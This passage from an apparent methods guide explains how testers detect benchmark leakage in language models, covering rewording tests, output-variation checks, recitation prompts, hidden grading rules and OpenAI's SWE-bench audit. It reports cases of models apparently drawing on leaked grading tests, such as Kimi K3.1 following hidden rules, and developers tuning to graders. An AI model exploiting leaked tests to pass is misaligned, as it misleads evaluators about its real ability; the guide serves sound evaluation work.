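| Model | Gain on the leaked wording | Gain on unseen paraphrases | Gap a rewording test would see |
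|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24 points | 15 points | 9 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 13 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46 points | 36 points | 10 points |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18 points | 21 points | −3 points |
| Average | 25 points | 19 points | 6 points |

On average, 76% of the gain carried over to paraphrases, with a 95% interval of 50% to 113%. These models are tiny by current standards and the leak was concentrated, so the share could be quite different in a large commercial model.

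Rewording a question keeps the facts its answer depends on, and a model can link a memorised answer to those facts rather than to the exact wording. In the DiagnosisArena example, any fair rewrite must still give the patient's symptoms and scan findings. A model that associates those findings with the published case will still do so when the sentences change. A rewording test is even weaker if the model was trained on the case report but not on the benchmark. The original question is then already a paraphrase of the memorised text, so the model has no advantage on it over a reworded version.

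In the 600-question example, leakage adds 11 points to accuracy on the 300 older items. If 76% of that gain remained after rewording, accuracy would fall by only about 2.6 points, which a test with 300 items would usually miss. Finding no detectable drop therefore rules out a large dependence on exact wording, but the leak could still be large.

### Changing the answer

A tester can get around this by changing the question so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. Fang and colleagues also had GPT-4o write questions that contradicted the originals, but left the documents unchanged. Although models could reply "I don't know", on the HotpotQA benchmark Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the changed questions, and DeepSeek-V3 to 13%.

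These errors are more informative than a fall in accuracy, because the model gives the specific answer it would give from memory. They don't prove memorization, though, because the original answer was still in the documents and a model that misread the question could have copied it from there. The original answer may also still be correct for some of the automatically written questions.

MaxxBench, which Gavin and Justin Lo released in October 2026, applies the same idea to programming. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of the 113 software tasks in DeepSWE, a set from the company Datacurve. One change, for example, requires lower-case file names. The Los also updated the reference solutions and the tests that grade the work. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models, using four runs per original task and two per modified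 task.

| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy. Even if all runs of a task agreed and results on its two versions were unrelated, the 95% margin of error would be 12 to 13 points. The true margin is probably smaller because the tasks come in pairs.

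But the drops do not show that the original tasks leaked. A developer can train a model on many tasks of the same kind, or tune it to what the graders usually reward, without using a single test item. The model then does well on typical DeepSWE tasks but fails when a task has an unusual requirement. Qin and colleagues call this "benchmaxxing" and distinguish it from leakage. The modified tasks may also be harder, since an added requirement is one more thing to get wrong. Testing a model known to be free of leakage would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty, but neither of these two models is known to be free of it.

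Both explanations remain possible for Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026). According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the tasks are original and their solutions were never merged into the public projects they concern, so older training data should not contain them. However, the benchmark has been public since 30 May, including the files that grade each task, so any model trained after that date could have learned from them.

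If a model ignores the new requirement in a reworded task and does exactly what the original asked, it may have memorised the original. Qin and colleagues cite such a case from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench. Researchers edited a task so that it contradicted a rule found only in the hidden grading tests, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the hidden rule. This counts as evidence only if the rule is specific, because a model might follow a common rule, such as capitalising file names, by default.

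### Training on near-duplicates

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, show how a model can acquire a narrow skill of this kind. They studied semantic duplicates, training texts that pose essentially the same problem as a test item in different words. They searched part of the public training data of the open model Olmo 3 and found duplicates for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they tested from the contest site CodeForces. The usual filters for removing test items caught few of them, and the best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates.

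The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on copies or near-duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. MuSR consists of reasoning problems set in stories, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles.

| Benchmark | Training material | Change on the duplicated half | Change on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | +22 points | +21 points |
| MuSR | Near-duplicates | +20 to +22 points | +20 to +22 points |
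| MBPP | Exact copies | +17 points | +2 points |
| MBPP | Near-duplicates | +9 points | +7 points |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | +12 points | +7 points |
| ZebraLogic | Near-duplicates | −9 to +2 points | −9 to 0 points |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on items it had not trained on. This is a problem for a rewording test, because accuracy would rise on both the original and reworded items and the gap between them would stay small. Accuracy might also rise on private control items written in the benchmark's style. On ZebraLogic, however, training on near-duplicates barely raised accuracy, and training on the most heavily altered ones lowered it.

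These tests used a lot of duplicated material, so the researchers repeated the MuSR experiment at a duplication rate they considered realistic. For MBPP, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of training texts were true duplicates, or 4 in 10,000 for each test item. The researchers therefore mixed four near-duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items into 10,000 training examples. All three models tested (Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5) were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the other 125 items than after clean training.

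"Realistic" is debatable here because the rate comes from simple Python exercises, which many people write, and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. With all 125 items duplicated at once, MuSR material made up 5% of the training set. Published case reports of a rare heart anomaly are unlikely to have near-duplicates at anything like that rate.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend testing the model on a second benchmark from the same field. If it improves on the first but not on the second, it has probably learned the benchmark more than the ability. The model must do clearly better than guessing on the second benchmark. For MuSR, they used a detective-story test on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, close to the 24% expected from guessing, so the lack of improvement there is only weak evidence that the model had mainly learned MuSR. Training on near-duplicates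 of MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%, which suggests that the model had learned something more general.

### Measuring how much repeated answers vary

The best-known repeated-run test is CDD, short for "contamination detection via output distribution". Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, reasoned that training on an item makes a model more likely to produce one particular answer to it. The tester needs only the text of the answers and a way to set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. The usual procedure for each item is:

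1. Ask the question once at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. This gives the comparison answer.
2. Ask it 50 more times at temperature 0.8.
3. Cut all answers to 100 tokens, and count the edit distance between each of the 50 answers and the comparison answer. This is the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.
4. Count an answer as close if its edit distance is at most 5% of the length of the longest answer.
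5. Calculate the peakedness, which is the share of the 50 answers that are close.
6. Flag the item as leaked if the peakedness is above 1%.

Changing "a mobile strand of tissue" into "a highly mobile strand of tissue" takes one insertion, so the edit distance is 1 if every word is one token. Suppose the longest answer has 100 tokens, which makes the limit 5 edits. Three of the 50 answers are 0, 2 and 4 edits away from the comparison answer, and the other 47 are at least 30 edits away. The peakedness is 3/50, or 6%, so CDD flags the item. A single close answer would have been enough, because 1/50 is 2% and the threshold is 1%.

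CDD assumes that a model that has not memorised an answer would hardly ever repeat itself. If each token has a 95% chance of being the same, the chance that 100 tokens all match is 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). But that chance rises to 37% at 99% per token, and to 77% for a five-token answer at 95%. CDD is therefore unsuitable for questions with short answers, and it may flag a model that is merely confident or always uses the same phrases.

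Dong and colleagues tested CDD on open-weight models that they had trained on leaked items from HumanEval (programming) or GSM8K (mathematics). CDD correctly classified items as leaked or not in about 71% of cases on both benchmarks. The best of the six other methods they tried was correct in 56% of cases on HumanEval and 66% on GSM8K.

### CDD on a medical benchmark

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, used CDD to check MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions. The questions came from ten public datasets, so leakage was a real possibility. With the standard settings, CDD flagged 25.2% of the questions for MedGemma-27B and 11.8% for Llama-3.3-70B. It flagged less than 8% for each of the other nine models, including none for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B.

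The researchers then selected 200 questions that CDD had not flagged and compared the models' results on these with their results on the full set. The quality of the models' reasoning hardly changed, but the share of correct final answers fell noticeably for a few models, including MedGemma-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Zhou and colleagues conclude that leakage may have improved the models' answers but not their reasoning.

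Accuracy may have fallen instead because the flagged questions were easier. A model is likely to answer an easy question in much the same way each time, so CDD may flag easy questions more often than hard ones. Removing the flagged questions would then lower accuracy even if none of them had leaked. The researchers could have separated these explanations by testing each model on the questions flagged only for other models.

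CDD could not be used on OpenAI's o3, the model with the highest accuracy in the study (69.2%), because o3 does not let users set the temperature.

### When a model learns without reciting

The zero for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B does not mean that it had never seen the questions. In March, Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested CDD on small models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, that had definitely trained on the leaked items. Sela varied the number of copies of each item in the training data and how much of the model the training could change. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that is trained while the rest of the model stays fixed.

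The table shows how often two methods correctly distinguished leaked GSM8K items from clean ones in the largest model. Guessing would give 50%. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text, so a low value suggests that the model was trained on it.

| What the training changed | Copies of each item | CDD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small adapter | 10 | 51% | 78% |
| Large adapter | 1 | 50% | 75% |
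| Large adapter | 10 | 92% | 100% |
| Whole model | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Whole model | 10 | 96% | 100% |

CDD worked only when the model had learned to reproduce the solutions almost word for word. In Sela's example, a girl has 18 crayons, loses half and buys 20 more. The fully trained model repeated the stored solution and correctly answered 29. The model with the small adapter had also seen the problem ten times, but it answered 42 at temperature 0 and 38 in another sample. Because its answers varied, CDD did not detect that it had seen the problem. Changing the temperature, the closeness limit or the number of samples did not help.

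These models are far smaller than any a benchmark builder would normally test, and Sela warns against applying the results to larger ones. Dong and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters, in which even a small adapter has millions of parameters to store a text. The study also measures whether an item was in the training data, not whether this raised the score. A model that still gets the crayon problem wrong has gained no points from the leak. A model that learns the correct answer and explains it differently each time is more worrying, and the models in Opoku and Banahene's experiments may have done this.

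Perplexity did better throughout, but it requires the probability the model assigns to each token of the question. A tester can calculate these probabilities for an open-weight model, whereas many closed models return only text. Sela also chose the best threshold for each method after seeing the results, so the figures in the table are more favourable than a tester could expect in practice.

### Ordinary variation between runs

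A model's score can also change between runs of the same questions, because its answers involve some chance. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering each of 300 items correctly. Its score then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points from run to run, and a difference of up to 8 points between two runs would not be unusual. If it always gets the same 40% of items right, its score does not change. Most models are somewhere in between, so the tester has to measure the variation.

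The simplest way to measure chance variation is to run the original wording twice and count how many answers change from right to wrong or the reverse. If 20 of 200 items change between two identical runs, and 22 change between the original and the new wording, the rewording had little effect beyond chance. If the original items leaked, more answers should also change from right to wrong under the new wording than from wrong to right.

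Averaging several runs reduces this noise. The DeepSWE leaderboard runs every model through the whole set four times, which halves the standard deviation, and reports an interval for the variation between runs. However, more runs do not make up for having too few items. Opoku and Banahene retrained their four models with different random settings, and the effect of the leak on the original wording varied by 8 to 9 points for each model. The three extra rounds hardly narrowed the interval for the share of the gain that remains after paraphrasing, because they all used the same 200 items.

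Noise can make CDD flag clean items. In an example from Dong and colleagues, 0.35% of the sampled answers matched exactly before the researchers had leaked anything. If that chance were the same for every item, CDD with 50 samples per item would flag 16% of clean items, because each of these would have at least one match (1 − 0.9965⁵⁰). Real matches probably cluster on a few items, which would make the rate lower. A tester can measure the false alarm rate by running CDD on control items that have never been public. If CDD flags 20% of those, a rate of 25% on the benchmark is little evidence of a leak.

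## Prompting the model to reveal what it has memorised

Rewording tests and repeated runs detect memorisation indirectly, through changes in a model's scores or answers. A tester can also test for it directly. In a withheld-information test, the tester removes something the model needs to solve the item and counts how often it still answers correctly. In a recitation test, the tester prompts the model to write out test material that is not in its input.

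### Withholding part of the item

For the item about accessory mitral valve tissue, the tester could give the model only the man's age and symptoms, leaving out the ultrasound and MRI findings. Palpitations, breathlessness and dizziness are too common to point to a rare mitral valve anomaly. A model that still gives this diagnosis has probably seen the case report or the benchmark item.

Some answers will be right by luck, so the tester needs to know the guessing rate, which is the accuracy of a model that has no memory of the items. With two possible labels, the guessing rate is often above 50%, because a model can always choose the more common label. With multiple-choice questions, the options may contain clues; for example, the correct one may tend to be the longest. With numerical answers, the rate depends on the tolerance. If a value could lie anywhere between 10 and 50 and the grader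 accepts anything within 1 of the right answer, a blind guess succeeds 5% of the time (2/40). If the tester counts an item as solved when at least one of four attempts succeeds, that rate rises to 19%.

Measuring the guessing rate is safer than deriving it. The tester writes control items that resemble the benchmark items but have never been public, such as invented patients with common symptoms and rare diagnoses, and withholds the same information from both sets. If the model gets 2% of the controls right, it should get about six of 300 benchmark items right by luck. It would get 11 or more right by luck only about 4% of the time.

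An estimate of the share of answers the model remembers is:

memorised share = (observed accuracy − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

This assumes that the model always answers correctly when it remembers the item, and otherwise guesses as well as it does on the controls.

### Tests without the code or the computation

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, used a withheld-information test on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs. Just over half contain a deliberate security flaw. The researchers gave three models only each program's name, such as "BenchmarkTest00171", and asked whether it was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.6% of the time, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%.

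Xiong and Zhang conclude that the models had not memorised the labels. The scores do look like guessing. A model that always answered "vulnerable" would match Claude's score, because 51.64% of the programs are vulnerable. But if the test covered all 2,740 cases, the margin of error is about 1.9 points, so Claude could still have memorised up to 7% of the labels, or about 190 cases.

The bigger problem is that a model might recognise a program from its code and remember the label without having linked either to the case number. The test therefore rules out widespread memory of a list of names and labels, but not memory that the code would trigger. The researchers also searched 15,636 agent transcripts for phrases such as "I've seen this before" and found none, but a model can use a memorised answer without mentioning it.

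*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has 111 tasks based on 20 published astrophysics papers. In each task, an agent receives the data and the paper with its key results masked, and has to reproduce one or more numbers. To test whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers removed the tools for running code and made the models submit their best guess for every task.

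| Model | Normal score | Score without running code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 1.8% |
| o3 | 16% | 8.3% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 8.0% |

Ye and colleagues tested seven models, and all stayed below 9%. They believe that leakage is not a concern in their setup, though they caution that the rate is not a strict upper limit. Their view seems reasonable for GPT-5. But o3 and o4-mini score more than half as high without code as they normally do, so if these models solved the same tasks both times, most of their successes needed no computation.

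Even then, not all of those successes would necessarily come from memory. Ye and colleagues call the figures memorisation rates but do not subtract a guessing rate, and a model may be able to estimate a physical quantity from theory. The tasks also differ in how much a correct guess reveals. One asks for the number of stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the answer is 864,268. Nobody would guess that figure by luck, whereas a correct answer is weak evidence of memorisation when the value is rounded and the tolerance is generous. A tester should therefore examine the successful guesses individually.

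Masking the results also mattered, because some agents scored at least 15 to 20 points higher when the researchers left the numbers in the papers. These agents copied the numbers, often after failing to do the calculation. In a test that withholds information to detect memorisation, a model can appear to have memorised an answer when part of it was still in the item.

### Search questions without search

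The simplest version of this test for a benchmark that is supposed to require web search is a closed-book run, in which the model answers without tools. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports such runs for six models on four benchmarks. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions, more than the 28% that Pang and colleagues found for GPT-5.5.

However, the two figures are based on different rules. Pang and colleagues allowed one reply per question, while the 44.5% includes every question that MiniMax got right at least once in four attempts. If MiniMax were equally likely to get each question right, its accuracy on a single attempt would be about 14%. Because some questions are easier than others, the actual figure could be anywhere from 11% to 44.5%.

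Lucky guesses cannot explain much of this. The paper introduces a benchmark of 335 questions in the same style, each depending on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before its construction. People needed about as much effort to answer these questions as the BrowseComp ones, but every model scored below 2% without search, which is close to a measured guessing rate for questions of this kind.

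The models must therefore have drawn on their training to answer the BrowseComp questions, but not necessarily on leaked copies of those questions. The paper states that closed-book success does not prove memorisation. It also reports that Seed 2.0 scored 50.2% on HLE without tools. This score is even weaker evidence of memorisation, because HLE's questions were written for models without search, so disabling tools removed nothing needed to answer them.

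The researchers then gave the models a search tool but removed the documents that supported each answer. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed document collection in which annotators have marked those documents. Only irrelevant and misleading documents remained. The table shows the share of questions each model solved at least once in four attempts.

| Model | No search | Search without the supporting documents |
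|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |

Removing the search tool is a better way to measure memory than keeping it but limiting it to documents that cannot supply the correct answer. Every model did much worse with such documents than with no search at all. A tester who ran only that version would conclude that MiniMax could answer 8% of the questions from memory, when it could answer at least 44.5%. Misleading pages may have led the models away from answers they already had, or the models may have dropped answers for which they found no support.

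The paper's interpretation is that the models mostly use search to confirm their own guesses. In the transcripts, over half of each model's queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. A reviewer can apply the same test to a single item. If the correct answer appears in a query before any retrieved page mentions it, the model did not find it by searching.

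### Letting a base model keep writing

A recitation test provides more direct evidence, because evaluators can compare the output with the test file. The most systematic recent example is the continuation test that Qin and colleagues ran on 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026). Four base models answered a test question and then kept writing.

Normally, a program stops a model after its answer. Qin and colleagues disabled every stopping signal, so the model kept writing until it reached a limit of 256 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the benchmark. They compared its full output with the items in the same test set, except the question and examples it had been shown. They used these runs only to find leaked items and measured the models' scores separately.

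An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, all the answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. The comparison ignored capitalisation, spacing and the order of the options, but did not accept paraphrases. For programming tasks, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different working program did not count.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
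|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science quiz) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

In one run, ERNIE answered an OpenBookQA question and then wrote out the next 15 items in the order of the test file, 14 of them perfectly. It is unlikely to have learned that order from scattered quotations on the web, so its training data very probably contained the file or a copy of it. According to Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), the company released the model as it stood at the end of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, so the items must have been in the pre-training data. The recitation doesn't show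 whether anyone included them on purpose.

Two rows of the table are misleading. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval with stricter tests, and ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of those questions. But ERNIE rarely matched the reference solutions, which can differ between versions of the dataset, so the strict rule missed nearly all of the leak.

The WinoGrande figures, by contrast, are false alarms. The benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence can write the other without ever having read it, and all four models did so at about the same rate. Qin and colleagues make the same point. A tester should therefore look for long passages or arbitrary details, such as a typing error, before treating a match as recitation.

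### What the recited items did to the scores

Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average with the leaked items marked wrong. The table also includes a looser version of their rule, which counts an item as leaked even if the model reproduces only the question.

| Average over 20 benchmarks | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
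| Leaked items marked wrong, strict rule | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |
| Leaked items marked wrong, question alone | 74.45 | 76.41 | 71.06 | 60.93 |

ERNIE comes last under both rules. The smaller losses are less meaningful because the recalculation also marks the WinoGrande twins wrong, which accounts for about half a point of each model's loss. That half point is over a third of the loss for both DeepSeek and Hy3 under the strict rule.

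The rule is deliberately harsh, so the 16.6-point loss is also not an estimate of how much leakage raised ERNIE's score. The published figures allow a better comparison, between ERNIE's accuracy on the items it recited and its accuracy on the rest.

| Benchmark | Items recited | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 158 of 164 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 427 of 500 | 99% | 97% |
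| GSM8K | about 1,056 of 1,319 | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA | 155 of 448 | 76% | 50% |

On GPQA, ERNIE's accuracy was 26 points higher on the items it recited than on the rest, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 35. Dropping the recited items would lower its score from 59% to 50%, and marking them wrong would lower it to 33%. On OpenBookQA the difference was tiny, even though ERNIE recited most of the test. Either ERNIE is good at these easy questions, or it had also memorised the other items but did not recite them. Recitation shows that an item was in the training data, but a tester needs a separate comparison to find out how much that raised the score.

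### Rules that appear only in hidden tests

Continuation works well on base models because they extend whatever text they are given. Assistant models are trained to answer and then stop, and with a closed model the tester may be unable to switch off the stopping signal. For these models, testers can instead look for details in the output that could only have come from the grading files.

Qin and colleagues cite a November report by Schaeffer and Räuker on Kimi K3.1 and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model's output included grading rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, which never happened with its predecessor, Kimi K3.

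Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in two ways. In the first, the models solved the tasks normally, and the researchers used an automatic judge to look for hidden rules that neither the instructions nor any earlier tool output had mentioned. In the second, the researchers asked the models to list their instructions and prefilled their reasoning, which means the researchers wrote its opening words themselves.

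| Tasks with a suspected hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| When listing its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying the vocal ranges. When asked for its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. In another task, the model considered an extra correction to a measurement of radioactivity but rejected it because of a prohibition that was not in its instructions. It then submitted a value that the hidden test accepts.

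Some of these matches could also be guesses. Choirs have conventional vocal ranges, so a model could produce plausible limits from general knowledge of music without having seen the test. When listing instructions, Kimi K3 produced a suspected rule on about 9% of tasks, compared with 51.5% for K3.1 Pro. Even if all of K3's cases were good guesses, guessing at that rate would account for only a small part of K3.1 Pro's. The comparison is rough, because the newer model may also be better at guessing what a grader would check and because an automatic judge identified all the suspected rules. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the case mentioned earlier, in which Kimi K3.1 kept to a hidden rule after researchers had changed the task to contradict it.

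### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public Python projects. The model has to repair the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark in February.

The first clue of memorisation came from OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. But the model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

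OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, original repair and tests. It had up to 15 turns to draw out details, and could change its prompts or write the start of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information the reply contained about the task. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself, and people reviewed the examples before publication.

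All three models reproduced the original repair or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. OpenAI does not say how many, so the audit shows that there was leakage but not how much. Some of the three published examples are stronger evidence than others.

- Gemini received only a task's identifier and wrote out the repair, including the new search pattern and the line numbers. This is very hard to explain without exposure to the repair.
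- Claude quoted a programmer's comment and the code below it word for word. The original repair had deleted these lines, so they had been in the public project before. Claude could have learned them from any older copy of the code.
- GPT-5.2 received a hint saying that the software should not query the database when the username is missing. It produced the same two new lines as the original repair, but put them in a different place. A competent programmer could have written them from the hint.

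An interrogator that knows the answer can ask more pointed questions, but every hint it gives makes a correct reply weaker evidence of memorisation. The tester should therefore save the complete exchange and judge only the parts of the reply that the hints did not contain.

The audit also found a reason exposure would help on this benchmark in particular. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Some tests rejected working repairs for lacking a function name that the description never mentioned. A model that remembers the original repair can pass such a task, which even a model that is good at programming may otherwise fail.

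OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same prompting revealed fewer and milder cases of memorisation and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken, so it is not a sound benchmark despite the lower leakage.

### Why a failure to recite is weak evidence

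A successful recitation test is much more informative than an unsuccessful one. Suppose that a fifth of the items leaked, as in the older half of the 600-question example. When tested, the model reproduces one in ten leaked items, and one in 10,000 clean items by coincidence. If the model reproduces an item, the probability that the item leaked rises from 20% to 99.6%. If it does not, the probability falls only to 18.4%.

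A model might fail to recite a leaked item for many reasons. The prompt may not be enough to trigger recall, the output limit may be too short, or the developer may have trained the model not to reproduce long texts. The model may also have learned the answer without the wording. With DiagnosisArena, a model may also have read only the original case report, in which case it could not recite the benchmark item. The tester would have to prompt it with the report's title or opening sentences and look for details that the prompt leaves out, such as the length of the strand.

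The tester can make a negative result more informative by trying the same prompts on material the model has certainly memorised. If the prompts draw out nothing there either, the test is too weak to be useful. OpenAI's finding on SWE-bench Pro deserves some weight because the same procedure had succeeded on SWE-bench Verified.

### Discarding items that models already solve

Some benchmark builders discard the items a model solves without asking why it can solve them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StudyBench*, did this for a physics benchmark made from public textbook exercises and olympiad problems. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, eight attempts at each problem, and kept the olympiad problems it never solved and the textbook problems it solved at most once. They argue that this removes any answer the model has memorised well enough to produce consistently.

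That is true, but like the filter in DiagnosisArena, this one also removes clean problems. It removes even more of them because it uses eight attempts instead of two. A problem that the model solves by reasoning in 40% of attempts has only a 1.7% chance (0.6⁸) of being kept. The number of discarded problems therefore doesn't measure leakage.

Items that the model remembers imperfectly can also pass the filter. If the model recalls an answer in one attempt out of ten, the item has a 43% chance of passing. Many of the problems have several parts, and the filter counts a problem as solved only if a single attempt gets every part right. Qwen3-8B never did this on the 90 olympiad problems in the final benchmark, but it solved 56% of their separate parts in at least one of eight attempts. Those answers could come from memory or from reasoning.

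The protection applies only to the model used as the filter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their filter is defined relative to Qwen3-8B. On the same problems, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 59% of the textbook set and 40% of the olympiad set in a single attempt. Opus 4.7 is a far stronger model, so much of this may be due to ability, but the filter does not show that its answers are free of leakage.

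Filtering also makes comparisons between models unfair. It removes the items that the filter model did well on, including some it solved by luck, while other models' lucky successes still count. StudyBench lists Qwen3-8B's score for complete olympiad problems as zero because the selection guarantees it. The model would probably solve a few in a fresh set of attempts, so small gains after further training are hard to interpret.

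For a test of diagnostic reasoning, a builder could instead filter on the version that withholds information, discarding a case if the model names the diagnosis from the age and symptoms alone and keeping it if the model needs the scan findings. This removes fewer of the cases that a model can solve by reasoning, but it still misses memorised cases that the model recalls only when given the findings. The builder should run the filter with several of the strongest current models, save the discarded items, and repeat the check when a new model comes out.

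## Checking the sources of correct answers by hand

The checks described so far examine the model's scores, answers and transcripts for leakage. A source check is a search for published pages that could have supplied the correct answers. It works for any model, open or closed, and other people can read the pages it finds. Unlike a successful recitation test, however, it cannot show that the model read the material.

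### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of the correctly answered items and another of the wrongly answered ones. Mix them, and don't tell the reviewer which is which.
2. Search for each item in three ways: for the question, for the answer, and for both together. Spend the same amount of time on every item.
3. Open every promising page in full. Save a copy, the address and the matching passage.
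4. Establish when the page first showed the answer, and compare that date with the model's training cutoff.
5. Grade the match on a fixed scale.
6. Have a second reviewer repeat a share of the items, say a third, without seeing the first reviewer's grades. Include items for which the first reviewer found nothing.
7. Compare how often the correct and the wrong answers have a page that gives the answer away.

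For the item about accessory mitral valve tissue, a checker might first search for "highly mobile strand" and "left ventricular outflow tract", the medical name for the channel where the strand lay. The second search would be for case reports of accessory mitral valve tissue. The third would combine the diagnosis with the most unusual details, such as the 25 mm length.

Dates printed on pages are as unreliable here as they are in date filters, but web archives keep dated copies of many pages. An archived copy from before the cutoff that contains the answer proves that the answer was already online, but failing to find one doesn't rule that out. If the model could search during the test, the relevant date is the day of the run instead of the cutoff.

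The reviewer's own searches can also expose a private benchmark, so it is safer to search only for fragments of the question, and only after the final run.

| Grade | What the page contains | Example for the heart item |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Topic only | The subject, but no matching case or question | An encyclopedia article on the anomaly |
| 2. Similar item | Another case or question of the same kind | A report on a different patient with the anomaly |
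| 3. Question without answer | The same case or question, with no answer given | A quiz page that hides the diagnosis from visitors |
| 4. Answer in another form | The same case or problem with its answer, in different words | The journal report on this patient |
| 5. Question and answer on one page | The item's own wording with the reference answer | A copy of the DiagnosisArena file |

Only pages with grade 4 or 5 reveal the answer. A page that contains a multiple-choice question with all its options, but doesn't mark the right one, gets a 3. Reviewers need the full text to grade a source. They could not decide between grades 2 and 4 from the abstract of the report by Nielsen and colleagues, which describes a patient without symptoms, unlike the patient in the item.

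### Why correct answers come first

A leaked item raises the score only if the model gets it right. In the 600-question example, 57 of the model's 273 correct answers (21%) were on leaked items, compared with 3 of its 327 wrong answers (1%). Searching for the sources of wrong answers therefore turns up very little.

As a control, the reviewer also needs to search for the correct answers to some items the model got wrong. The model may not have used a page the reviewer finds, because the developer may never have collected it or may have filtered it out. Suppose the reviewer finds the answer online for six of 60 items the model answered correctly. If they also find it for six of 60 items the model got wrong, the pages probably made little difference. If they find it for none of the wrong ones, they have more reason to suspect leakage, since a split this uneven would occur by chance only about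 3% of the time.

Even then, the items with matching pages may simply have been easier, since common diseases are easier to diagnose and have more pages about them. Comparing items of similar difficulty from the same specialty reduces this problem. Hiding the model's results from the reviewer also helps, because someone who suspects leakage may search harder when they know the model was right.

### An audit of two Polish medical exams

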